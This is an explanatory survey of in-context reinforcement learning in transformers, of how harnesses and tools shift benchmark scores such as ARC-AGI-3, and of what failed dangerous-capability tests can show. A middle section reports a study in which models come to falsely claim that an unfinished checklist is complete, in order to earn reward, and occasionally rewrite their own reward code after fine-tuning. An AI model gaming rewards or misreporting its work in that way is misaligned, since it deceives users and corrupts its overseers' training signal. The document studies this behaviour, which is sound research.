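Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained transformers to learn by trial and error with fixed weights. They worked at the AI company DeepMind, and their method, Algorithm Distillation, has three steps:

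1. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its final policy. They collected 2,000 of these "learning histories" for the simpler environments and 4,000 for the hardest one.
2. They trained a transformer on stretches of these histories to predict the next action from the observations, actions and rewards before it. This is the same kind of training that language models get, with actions in place of words.
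3. They gave the transformer a new task and an empty context and let it act. Its own actions and rewards filled the context, and its weights no longer changed.

The second step produces the ability because the policy in a learning history improves over time, so the next action often comes from a slightly better policy than the earlier ones. To predict that action well, a transformer has to learn how a record of past attempts leads to an improved one. To check this explanation, Laskin and colleagues trained the same network only on the play of experts who were no longer improving. In most settings, this version failed to explore or learn. When both versions started with a record of mediocre play, the expert-trained one stayed at about that level, while the other improved until it was nearly optimal.

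In the Dark Room test, an agent that knows its own position searches a 9 by 9 grid for an invisible goal, returning to the centre every 20 steps. In a harder version, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door, yet the transformer did nearly as well as possible on combinations that were mostly new to it. It also learned to find a hidden platform in a maze from images alone. In a game with ten options, Laskin and colleagues trained the transformer on versions where the odd-numbered options usually gave the highest rewards, then reversed this in the test. The transformer still did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm whose histories it had trained on.

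The transformer needed a context that held two to four whole attempts to learn a near-optimal policy. The first signs of learning appeared only when the context held about one attempt. With a shorter context, each attempt began without a record of the last.

This is a narrow kind of learning. Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, so the agent has to identify one of 81 cells, which takes log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3 bits. Locating both the key and the door takes about 12.7 bits. The result resembles the task recognition that Pan and colleagues tested with random labels, except that here the model had to explore to find the evidence that identifies the task.

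Algorithm Distillation also needs a lot of data, because the histories come from running a reinforcement learning algorithm thousands of times. Its training is unstable too. The ability to learn in context can fade as training goes on, as it can in other small transformers, and the training loss doesn't reliably show whether it is present. In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) tried to help by building in an attention pattern that looks for earlier places in the record where the last few steps were the same as now. With it, the network came close to the best possible score on the key-and-door task after training on 100 combinations, where the original method used 2,048. Zisman and colleagues report needing up to 27 times less data.

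They also tried random training settings in the Dark Room. They needed just over 20 tries to find a good combination with the built-in pattern and more than 400 without it. They stopped every run after 10,000 training steps, which may have put the original method at a disadvantage, and neither version learned to generalise from only ten goals.

These experiments show that fixed weights can hold a method for learning by trial and error. Like Garg and colleagues' work on linear functions, they don't establish whether training on ordinary text produces such a method.

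### Ordinary language models and the five buttons

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested trial-and-error learning in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with no special training. They used a *multi-armed bandit*, a game of repeated choices among options with unknown rewards. One of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. In each of 100 rounds, the model received a description of the game and the record so far, then chose a button.

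The prompts varied in five ways. The model chose among either buttons or advertisements, with or without a hint to balance exploring against exploiting. The prompt contained either the raw list of past rounds or a summary of how often each option had been chosen and its average payoff. The model gave either one choice or a probability for each option, and it either reasoned first or answered at once.

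Total reward is a poor measure over 100 rounds, because luck swamps a difference of 0.2 per round. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted the runs in which the player never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. They also measured how evenly the player spread its choices, as five times the share of rounds that went to the least-pressed button. A score of 1 means it pressed all the buttons equally often. The table has a selection of their results, from 1,000 runs for each standard algorithm and ten for each GPT-4 prompt:

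| Player | Runs that never used the best button in the last 50 rounds | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, summary in place of the raw list | 60% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, the same with a second reminder to reason | 0% | 0.33 |

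With the basic prompt, GPT-4 got stuck about as often as the greedy player. In a longer test of 500 rounds, it got stuck in more than 60% of runs. When it answered with probabilities, it never got stuck, but it kept pressing all the buttons at similar rates and never settled on the best one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged that only the last prompt in the table avoided both faults. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout.

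With only ten runs per prompt, the difference between three failures and none could easily be chance. A repeat with 40 runs of 200 rounds is better evidence. The successful prompt failed 3% of the time with the summary and 12% of the time with the raw list, so the summary did part of the task for the model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that such a summary may not be available in more complicated problems, where an agent might see each situation only once or twice.

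Newer models have overcome part of this difficulty. Harris and Slivkins tested exploration and exploitation separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025, since updated to cover GPT-5 models). To test exploitation, they gave a model a finished record of results for five buttons and asked which had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the record was long or the averages were close. GPT-5-mini got it right every time.

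That explains some of GPT-4's failures, since a player that can't work out the averages from a raw list can't use them. But it doesn't show that GPT-5-mini would do well in the full game, because a greedy player, which always picks the highest average, can get stuck on button B.

Harris and Slivkins also tried games in which the best button depends on numbers shown on a screen. The models did worse with more buttons, more numbers on the screen and more past rounds. Linear regression beat every model tested on a text version of this game, including GPT-5.2, even though the true relationship wasn't linear and the regression got only about 70% right. GPT-4 did better than GPT-5.2 on a small numerical version when it could write and run Python code.

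The models could help with exploration when the set of possible actions was huge, such as every title one could give a scientific paper. They could propose a short list worth trying, and an ordinary bandit algorithm could then test the candidates. Here the weights supply knowledge about papers and titles, and the bandit algorithm, a separate program, learns from the rewards.

### Feeding back past answers with scores

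Bandit tasks give a language model little chance to use what it knows. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) studied tasks where prior knowledge helps. After each answer, they added it to the prompt with a numerical score labelled "Reward" and asked again. One version alternated between telling the model to give an answer completely unlike the earlier ones and telling it to use the earlier ones to earn a higher reward. Another let the model choose between the two instructions.

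One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 played the game and, under a separate prompt, scored each step from 0 (24 is now impossible to reach) to 3 (24 is certainly reachable). In one example the numbers were 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model computed 9 + 10 = 19 and then 19 − 13 = 6, which left 4 and 6. Both steps scored 3. It then added 6 and 4 to get 10, which scored 0. A player that uses the scores would keep the first two steps and change the third, because 6 × 4 = 24.

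After 50 rounds, GPT-4.1 had found a correct answer to 90% of 100 problems when the instructions alternated, and to 84% when it chose for itself. A single attempt solved 6%. *Best-of-N*, which makes many independent attempts and keeps the best, solved 49%. Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which the model criticises its own attempts in words, solved 47% and 44%.

If every attempt at every problem had an independent 6% chance of success, 50 attempts would solve about 95% of the problems. Best-of-N solved only 49%, so GPT-4.1 must have had almost no chance on about half the problems and presumably kept making similar mistakes on them. A record of earlier attempts helps a model avoid repeating itself even if it ignores the scores, so the comparison with best-of-N can't establish that GPT-4.1 learned from the rewards.

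The method also raised scores on other tasks, by smaller margins. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments with rewards from the environment, GPT-4.1 mini reached 88 points out of 100, against 75 for best-of-N and 83 for Self-Refine. Song and colleagues write that their method consistently beat Self-Refine and Reflexion on a range of other models and tasks, but their results include exceptions. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 80% of problems with their method and 83% with Self-Refine. In several other comparisons, their method only tied a rival method.

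### Do the models use the rewards?

Song and colleagues tested whether the rewards mattered. The gains shrank when they removed the rewards and asked only for different answers, and also when they kept only the last three attempts. Both results support the view that the model learns from rewards, but neither control isolates their effect. The run without rewards also dropped the instruction to improve on earlier attempts. A further control set every reward to zero, which gives the model false information about its good attempts rather than no information.

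Their best evidence comes from a task the model could not solve from memory. They took 30 papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended, gave the model only each title, and asked it to write the abstract. The reward was *ROUGE recall*, a measure of how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. With rewards in the context, the score kept rising over 200 rounds and reached 0.59.

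In this test, information about the hidden abstract can reach the model only through the score. If the score has two decimal places, each round supplies at most about 6.7 bits, so 200 rounds could supply up to about 1,300 bits. A model could use this information by adding a word, seeing whether the score went up, and keeping or dropping the word. More simply, it could write longer and longer abstracts, since recall has no penalty for extra words, and this may account for some of the rise.

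Song and colleagues also examined attention heads in Qwen3-32B. When they gave random rewards to past answers, 29% of the heads they checked attended more or less to an answer depending on its reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance. So the reward affects the network's internal processing, but this doesn't show whether it improves the answer. Similarly, Lepori and colleagues found word maps in models that couldn't use them.

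*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, April 2026) produced large gains with rewards that were often wrong. The method had no correct answers to give its models, so it based the rewards on votes. For each question, the system finds similar questions without answers. The model answers each of these eight times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. The system tells the model whether each of its answers matched, the model writes comments on its own reasoning, and all of this goes into the context. The model then answers the original question several times and takes another vote.

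On AIME 2024, the small model Qwen2.5-7B went from 7.9% to 18.8%, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a 138% improvement. The test has 30 problems, so the average number solved rose from about 2.4 to about 5.6. On AMC, an easier competition, the same model rose from 34.8% to 55.3%.

Some of the gain comes from voting, because the baseline answers only once. When Jiang and colleagues gave each method the same number of tokens, one round of their method scored 71.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 69.6% for best-of-16. That difference is seven problems and could be chance. On AMC, their method led best-of-16 by more, 53.0% to 43.4%, but that is eight problems out of 83, and Reflexion scored higher than both, at 55.4%.

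They also replaced the real rewards with spurious ones. On what appears to be the same set of 500 problems, accuracy was between 70% and 71.5% with real rewards and generally below 69% with spurious ones. The baseline was about 61%, judging by the overall gain they report, so the model kept a good part of its improvement even when the rewards were meaningless. Accuracy often fell in the later rounds, when the record was longer, and Qwen3-8B sometimes ended up below its starting point on AMC.

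Jiang and colleagues argue that voting gives reliable rewards even on hard problems. On AIME 2024 the voted answer was right only 16.6% of the time, but the reward was right 71.7% of the time, because a wrong answer usually differs from a wrong vote and is correctly marked wrong. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds. If a model solves 8% of the problems, a system that marks every answer wrong will be right about 92% of the time while giving the model no information.

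Kwon, Koh and colleagues (October 2026) tested the effect of rewards more directly in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* Like Song and colleagues, they fed raw attempts and their rewards back to the model, using six models and four benchmarks. Flipping the rewards, making them random or removing them left the improvement almost unchanged, even when the prompt asked the model to explore, exploit or reason about the rewards. The rewards had a detectable but small effect. Shuffled or corrupted attempts also helped as much as real ones.

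Flipping the rewards is a harsher test than setting them all to zero, because a model that relied on flipped rewards should move towards its worst attempts. Kwon and colleagues' result should probably count for more on tasks of this type, since they also tested more models than Song and colleagues used in their controls. The result resembles the early finding that random labels in a prompt do little harm. In both cases, the examples seem to help for reasons other than the information they were supposed to carry, perhaps by showing the format or moving the model away from its usual first answer.

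The content of the record must matter in some tasks, though. Jiang and colleagues found that similar questions in the context helped more than random ones, and that questions from an unrelated field, such as medical questions before a mathematics problem, generally helped least. In a bandit, the rewards are the only clue to which button is best, so no player can beat chance without them. Most likely, ordinary models can use rewards, with varying skill, when a task can't be solved without them, but much of their improvement on familiar tasks comes from seeing more attempts.

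### Raising the score without doing the task

A model that does respond to scores may raise its score without improving its work. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means earning a high reward in a way the task's designer did not intend. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues studied whether repeated attempts in one context lead models to do this. They used four OpenAI models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview.

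In the main test, a user has started an expensive experiment and asks the model to confirm that a checklist was complete before the launch. The user has no time to check and would be very upset to hear that something was missing. Most items are done, but some that were the model's own job are not, and it is too late to do them. The model earns a high reward for reporting that the list is complete and a low one otherwise. After a low reward, the model is shown its score, asked to reflect on how it could do better, and given another try with everything so far in its context.

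With a single attempt and no reflection, the models almost never made the false claim:

| Model | Single attempts | Share with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,240 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1,024 | 0.2% |
| o1-mini | 256 | 1.1% |

With repeated reflection, GPT-4o-mini made the claim in 2% of its sequences of attempts, and the other models did so in up to 97%. The more capable models made it more often and after fewer attempts. Extra attempts alone can't explain the high rates. Even at o1-mini's rate of 1.1%, a model would need about 300 independent attempts for a 97% chance of making the claim at least once, and the sequences with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the wider set of tasks had five or ten attempts. The two o1 models had only 32 sequences each, so their exact rates are uncertain.

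In one transcript, a model already fine-tuned somewhat on easier tasks of this kind first reported honestly that the list was incomplete. After getting a low reward, it wrote a plan to claim the list was complete and carried it out. Many cases were less clear-cut. Sometimes the model tried to complete the missing items, although the prompt had ruled this out.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also learned to game three other tasks, which involved flattering a user's philosophical opinions, overrating bad poetry, and a second version of the checklist. Neither managed the most extreme task, which was to rewrite the code that calculated its reward.

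The design made reward hacking more likely than it would be in ordinary use, because honest work never earned a high reward. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the request to do better. Repeatedly replying "try again" without a score might produce a similar result, and the findings of Kwon and colleagues suggest this is worth testing. The models are from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current models would reward hack.

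McKee-Reid and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the successful attempts, a common training method. In two of three runs, the model trained on attempts made with reflection rewrote its own reward function in rare cases, even without reflecting. Models trained on single attempts never did. The runs were small, but they show how behaviour that first appears in a context can be trained into the weights.

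### Was the better policy already in the weights?

On the fixed-function reading it always was, as is everything else that a fixed model can produce.

The stock reading, that a prompt selects a finished skill, fits these tasks better than it fit Kalamang. A machine with five buttons has only five policies worth settling on, any model can carry out all of them, and choosing one takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Finding the goal in the Dark Room likewise means picking one of 81 destinations. But the stock reading doesn't explain how the model chooses. The transformer that Laskin and colleagues trained on expert play had seen finished routes but couldn't find the right one in a new task, because it had never learned to search the room and return to where a reward had appeared. The learner reading, that the weights also hold general methods for learning from the context, explains why the version trained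 on learning histories succeeded.

For ordinary language models, whether trial and error adds anything new depends largely on where the reward comes from. When GPT-4.1 both played the Game of 24 and scored its own steps, no outside information about the answers entered the context. The better answers were therefore latent in a fairly strong sense, and the procedure brought them out by giving the model more computation and a record of its mistakes. A reward from the environment can add new information, such as the payoffs of a machine that a researcher has just set up or the wording of an abstract written after training ended. No model's weights contain this information, so the model has to learn it from the record, and the weights supply at most a method of learning.

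The checklist experiment used an outside reward to elicit something the models clearly could already do. From the start, any of them could have written that the list was complete, so only their disposition to do so changed. Since there were essentially two answers, one low score, or about one bit of information, was enough to rule out the honest one. On the view that prompting only surfaces what is already in the weights, the false report was latent all along, but GPT-4o-mini had not produced it once in 10,240 single attempts.

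## Do instructions, tools and memory reveal an ability or add one?

People rarely use a language model on its own. A chatbot or coding agent combines a model with a scaffold, also called a harness, which writes part of the prompt, runs tools, stores notes and decides when to call the model again. Two systems with the same model can get very different scores on the same test. Feeding GPT-4.1 its own past answers in the Game of 24, for example, greatly changed its score.

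Instructions, tools and memory don't change a model's weights, but they can add abilities as well as reveal existing ones, depending on what information or computation they supply.

### What each kind of addition supplies

*Step-by-step reasoning* gives a model more computation. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers at once can do only a fixed amount of work, however hard the question. Each token of working allows another pass through the network and stores a result that later passes can use. Qiu and colleagues' hand-built network runs its programs this way. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, on yes/no puzzles about who lies and who tells the truth. It got 52.8% right when it answered directly, little better than guessing, and 77.2% when it reasoned first.

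*Tools* supply information, exact computation, or both. A search engine retrieves facts, and a code interpreter runs a program and returns the result. The model still has to choose what to ask for and how to use the reply. A perfect calculator for addition and subtraction raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on a set of harder word problems from 23.5% to only 28.25%, and one for all four operations raised it to 32.0%. Most of the model's mistakes must have a cause other than arithmetic, such as choosing the wrong calculation.

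*Notes and memory* supply text that would otherwise drop out of the context. Notes the model wrote itself hold only what it once worked out or observed, but they save it from working everything out again. Memory can also hold outside material, such as a company's documents, which adds information in the same way as the Kalamang grammar did.

*Repeated attempts with selection* add computation, and the selection may also add information. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of including a correct answer. Picking one at random brings the chance back to 2%, so the gain depends on how the answer is chosen. A program that runs every candidate against real tests supplies up to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information from outside the model about which one works. When the model judges its own answers, that information comes from its weights.

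Selecting among an agent's attempts often works badly. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested agents on MLE-bench, where they build machine-learning programs for past competitions. One method made many independent attempts and submitted the one that scored best on the agent's own validation data. Its submissions ranked 6.8 percentile points lower against human entries than the best of those attempts would have.

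### What an addition is worth in training compute

It is hard to compare a calculator that helps with arithmetic and a prompt that helps with logic puzzles. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with the help of an addition. Let C′ be the amount of training computation that a model would need to reach the same score without help. The gain is

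C′ / C,

so a gain of 5 means that the addition is worth as much, on that test, as five times more training.

One of their estimates comes from Google's PaLM models. On two sets of maths problems, asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the model with 62 billion weights by more than moving up to the one with 540 billion did. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the computation was proportional to size, and the gain was about 540 / 62 ≈ 9. These are some of their estimates:

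| Addition | Gain in training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on some others | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on some maths tests, less on others | About 10 times higher |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts and maths, none on translation | Unchanged |
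| Agent that searches through many attempts | More than 10 on programming | About 80 times higher |
| 100 attempts and a trained checker | More than 26 on maths problems | About 200 times higher |

Most of the surveyed additions improved performance more than 5 times the training compute would have, and some improved it more than 20 times the compute would have. Some also involved a little fine-tuning, to teach the model to use the tools or to train the checker, so those gains come partly from changed weights.

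The estimates date from 2023 and are rough. Davidson and colleagues based them on published results and ran no experiments. The largest PaLM had too little training for its size, which inflates the figure of 9, and when they repeated the calculation for step-by-step reasoning with more recent models, the gains were smaller. The unit also becomes unreliable on tests where more training hardly helps. In one case, 200 times more compute had raised a score by 20 points, so Davidson and colleagues calculate that an addition worth 8 points has a gain of 200^(8/20) ≈ 8. If the same compute had raised the score by only 5 points, the same addition would have a gain of 200^(8/5) ≈ 4,800. The gain has no meaning for tasks that no bare model can do at all, such as browsing the web.

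Later studies mostly hold the model fixed and report the gain in percentage points. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. In Starace's own tests on questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning, the choice of scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 points. These results show that scaffolds still matter a great deal, but converting the gains into training compute would require knowing how much more training would have helped.

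Even an exact compute-equivalent gain would not show whether the addition revealed an ability or added one. A hint that prompts the model to use a skill it already has could have the same gain as a search engine that supplies missing facts.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions this takes compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's flagship model under two harnesses, at each setting for how much the model reasons:

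| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

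The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best under each harness. At equal effort the gap is between 36 and 81 points.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and, when a conversation gets too long, replaces earlier material with a shorter version (*compaction*).

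OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the official harness in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every game action, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

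Neither feature gives the model any information about the games. The adapter also didn't work by using more computation, since it cost less than the Standard harness at every setting and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both solved. It preserved results that Astra would otherwise have had to work out again. Retained reasoning is probably only part of the explanation, though. The adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there was presumably little or no private reasoning to keep. Most of that gain probably came from the way it handled the long record of the game.

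People disagree about which score reflects the model's own ability. ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got its score in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

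OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement presents 99.9% as the model's score without qualification. The company's argument for this, made in July about Sol, is that deleting the reasoning gives a misleading picture because OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained. *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents try to improve other language models by further training, offers some support. Models consistently scored higher in their own maker's scaffold than in the open-source OpenCode, except Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 17.1% in its own scaffold and 17.3% in OpenCode. Most combinations had only one run.

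Both of Astra's scores measure the model together with its harness, since the Standard harness also supplies a loop and a place for notes, and a model that answers a single request cannot play a game. ARC Prize's choice makes sense for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI has the better argument for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking between moves. The 99.9% is also good evidence that Astra's weights were sufficient for working out the games when it could remember its earlier work. The 62.7% measures how well Astra does when it has to decide what to write down and loses the rest.

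ARC Prize also tried a harness in which Astra could run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then others for combat and moving patrols, and a script that checked its predictions against what happened. The interpreter ran the programs exactly, but Astra wrote them using its weights and what it had learned by playing. ARC Prize counts the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

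Much smaller changes can affect scores on the same games. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) compared two versions of an agent running on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The first version's prompt told the model to keep working until it had finished. The second version's prompt told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure, and a script that knew nothing about the game then told it to continue. The second version scored 1.4 to 7.3 points higher on average, depending on the model and effort setting.

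Rodionov then had the script restart the game after a loss, which the model previously had to do itself. This closed roughly 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to an agent designed for ARC-AGI-3. The environment's description already explained when to restart, so the script made restarting reliable without giving the model new information. GPT-5.1 had a similar weakness on CL-bench, where it could list the rules in a document and still fail to follow them. Rodionov's improvements also used more tokens, and the experiments can't show how much of the gain came from better control and how much from extra computation.

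### Do stronger models need less help?

If elaborate scaffolds mostly compensate for a model's weaknesses, they should help less as models improve, and may eventually do harm. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested this with three prompts on grade-school maths problems. The first was the bare question, the second asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third added strict rules telling the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and to use no common sense or outside knowledge.

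| Model | Problems | Bare question | Step by step | Step by step with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | not given here | 96.4% | 94.0% |

In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't come, and she has invited 16 people. The answer is 12 bags. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and answered 9. The rules prevented this mistake. Khan attributes the reversal to GPT-5 no longer making such mistakes and instead taking the rules too literally.

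The evidence that the rules helped GPT-4o is weak. They fixed four problems and apparently broke none, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if the two prompts were equally good. GPT-5 solved about 31 fewer of the 1,317 problems with the rules, which is much less likely to be chance. But Khan ran each problem only once, on a single benchmark, and tested one set of rules, including one that forbids something a good reasoner needs. Khan's name for the GPT-5 version also contains a date in October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear exactly which model this was.

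Brilliantov and colleagues provide stronger evidence about scaffolds. They first compared a model that could only write a program and receive error messages with the same model working in a coding environment, where it could look at the data, run code and fix mistakes. Access to the environment made by far the largest difference they measured. They then added further machinery to a single long coding session and found no significant gain:

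| System | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|
| One agent in one long session | 55.7% |
| The same agent, encouraged to delegate to sub-agents | 45.2% |
| Three independent agents in parallel | 52.4% |
| Three parallel agents that can message one another | 33.3% |

With the strongest models, the single session matched or beat four published systems with far more elaborate designs. One of the four did better on average only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and the margin was within the statistical uncertainty. This pattern makes sense if running code provides information that the weights can't, namely what the program does on this data, while the other components provide planning that a strong model can do itself.

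Starace's results only partly fit this. He predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but his results contradicted that prediction. Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. The 28-point gap comes from Opus and excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

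Two features of Starace's experiment may explain much of the disagreement. He switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so a scaffold with a separate planning step may have supplied the step-by-step computation that the models would normally do themselves. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two. Elaborate scaffolding therefore seems to help less when a model can already reason and run code, and may still help a lot when it lacks one of these abilities.

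### An ability written into the weights

In all of these cases, removing the addition returns the model to its earlier performance. Rivadeneira Quintero instead had an AI agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5.5, insert new components into small models without training them on examples. One task was to add two numbers of up to 30 digits when prompted with "What is a + b? Reply with only the final number."

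Qwen2.5-1.5B is nearly incapable of long sums on its own. When it answered directly, it got at most 2% of sums right from 17 digits up. When it reasoned step by step, it got 15% right at 15 digits and none at 20. The agent could test its work on sums of up to 12 digits, but for longer ones it could ask only for an overall score at each length. All ten official attempts, five on this model and five on a smaller one, produced a model that solved all 3,000 hidden test problems, which had up to 30 digits.

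In one of them, the agent added 330 neurons and 90 attention heads across six existing layers. They work as follows:

1. One head checks that the prompt has the expected form. If it doesn't, the new parts output zero.
2. Other heads measure how long the numbers are and fetch the two digits in the column the model is about to write.
3. Neurons work out whether a carry arrives from the right. A column creates a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, and passes one along if they add up to exactly 9.
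4. The last layer adds the two digits and the carry, and makes the final digit of that sum the next token.

This is an ordinary method for addition, but the agent wrote it as weights, whereas a prompt would have stated it in words. The new parts look back over only a limited number of columns, a flaw that the test was unlikely to catch. In 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445, a carry from the last column has to travel through nine columns that each add up to 9, and in these models a run of five to eight such columns can cause an error. Random numbers rarely contain such a run, since each column has only a one-in-ten chance of adding up to 9.

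Ordinary fine-tuning on 25,600 examples of up to 12 digits gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a much narrower ability. It scored 91.5% on sums of up to 12 digits, 13.0% on 13 to 20 digits and 0% on longer sums.

The best evidence that an ability was missing comes from another task, in which the model reads a list of swaps between people holding objects and has to say who ends up with what. With five objects, guessing would be right 20% of the time, and Qwen2.5-1.5B got 14.4% even with the correct procedure written out in its prompt. After the agent's changes, the average was above 99%. This small model had been given the procedure but couldn't carry it out. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' terms, the ability was absent, at least under the four kinds of prompt that Rivadeneira Quintero tried.

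The claims come from one author, who plans to release the code only after a journal or conference accepts the paper. The results also depend on the hardware. On a laptop, three of five multiplication implants gave the same wrong answer to an example problem as the unmodified model. The new abilities are narrow. One of the modified addition models made exactly the same predictions as the original on about a million tokens of unrelated text, because the new parts respond only to their own form of question. The implants didn't help with word problems that involve addition. A calculator tool, by contrast, adds numbers of any length whenever the model understands the request well enough to pass it on. It requires no change to the weights, but the model loses the ability without the tool.

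## What can tests for dangerous capabilities conclude from a failed prompt?

Qwen2.5-1.5B could not keep track of swapped objects even with the procedure written out in its prompt, so this small model seems to have lacked the ability. People who test large models for dangerous capabilities would like to draw the same kind of conclusion about tasks such as breaking into a computer network. If a model fails with their best prompts and tools, they report that it can't do the task. Companies and governments use these reports to decide whether the model is safe to release.

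### From a failed test to a missing ability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the procedure that AI developers follow. A developer works out how a model could cause serious harm and designs test tasks that stand in for the harmful ones. Evaluators then try to get the model to do the test tasks, and a success triggers some action, such as holding back the release. If they can't, the developer concludes that the model is probably safe. That conclusion rests on three premises, which Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and justify in public:

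1. The evaluators have thought of every way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. A model that can cause the harm can also do the test tasks.
3. If the model could do the test tasks, the evaluators' prompts, tools and training would have got it to do them.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify their list of threats from people misusing a model, provided the evaluators know the field as well as the attackers do. Justifying a list of threats from a model acting on its own is harder, because a capable model might find a way to cause harm that no human considered.

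Test tasks can also miss a way to cause harm. Suppose a model fails a test that asks it to find a flaw in a server's software. An intruder might still use the model to write a convincing email that gets an employee to hand over a password, so the failed test is evidence of safety only if the intruder needs a software flaw.

The assumption that prompts only bring out what is already there matters most for the premise about prompts, tools and training. One success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, unless luck or a hint explains it. A failure shows only that the prompts tried were not enough. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and evaluators try only a tiny fraction of them. Yu and colleagues' NP-completeness result suggests that evaluators have no efficient way to rule out the rest.

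A failure can still be good evidence. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a skilled user could get the model to do the task, and let d be the probability that the test would reveal this ability if it existed. If the test never credits a model with an ability it lacks, then after a failure

P(able | failed) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

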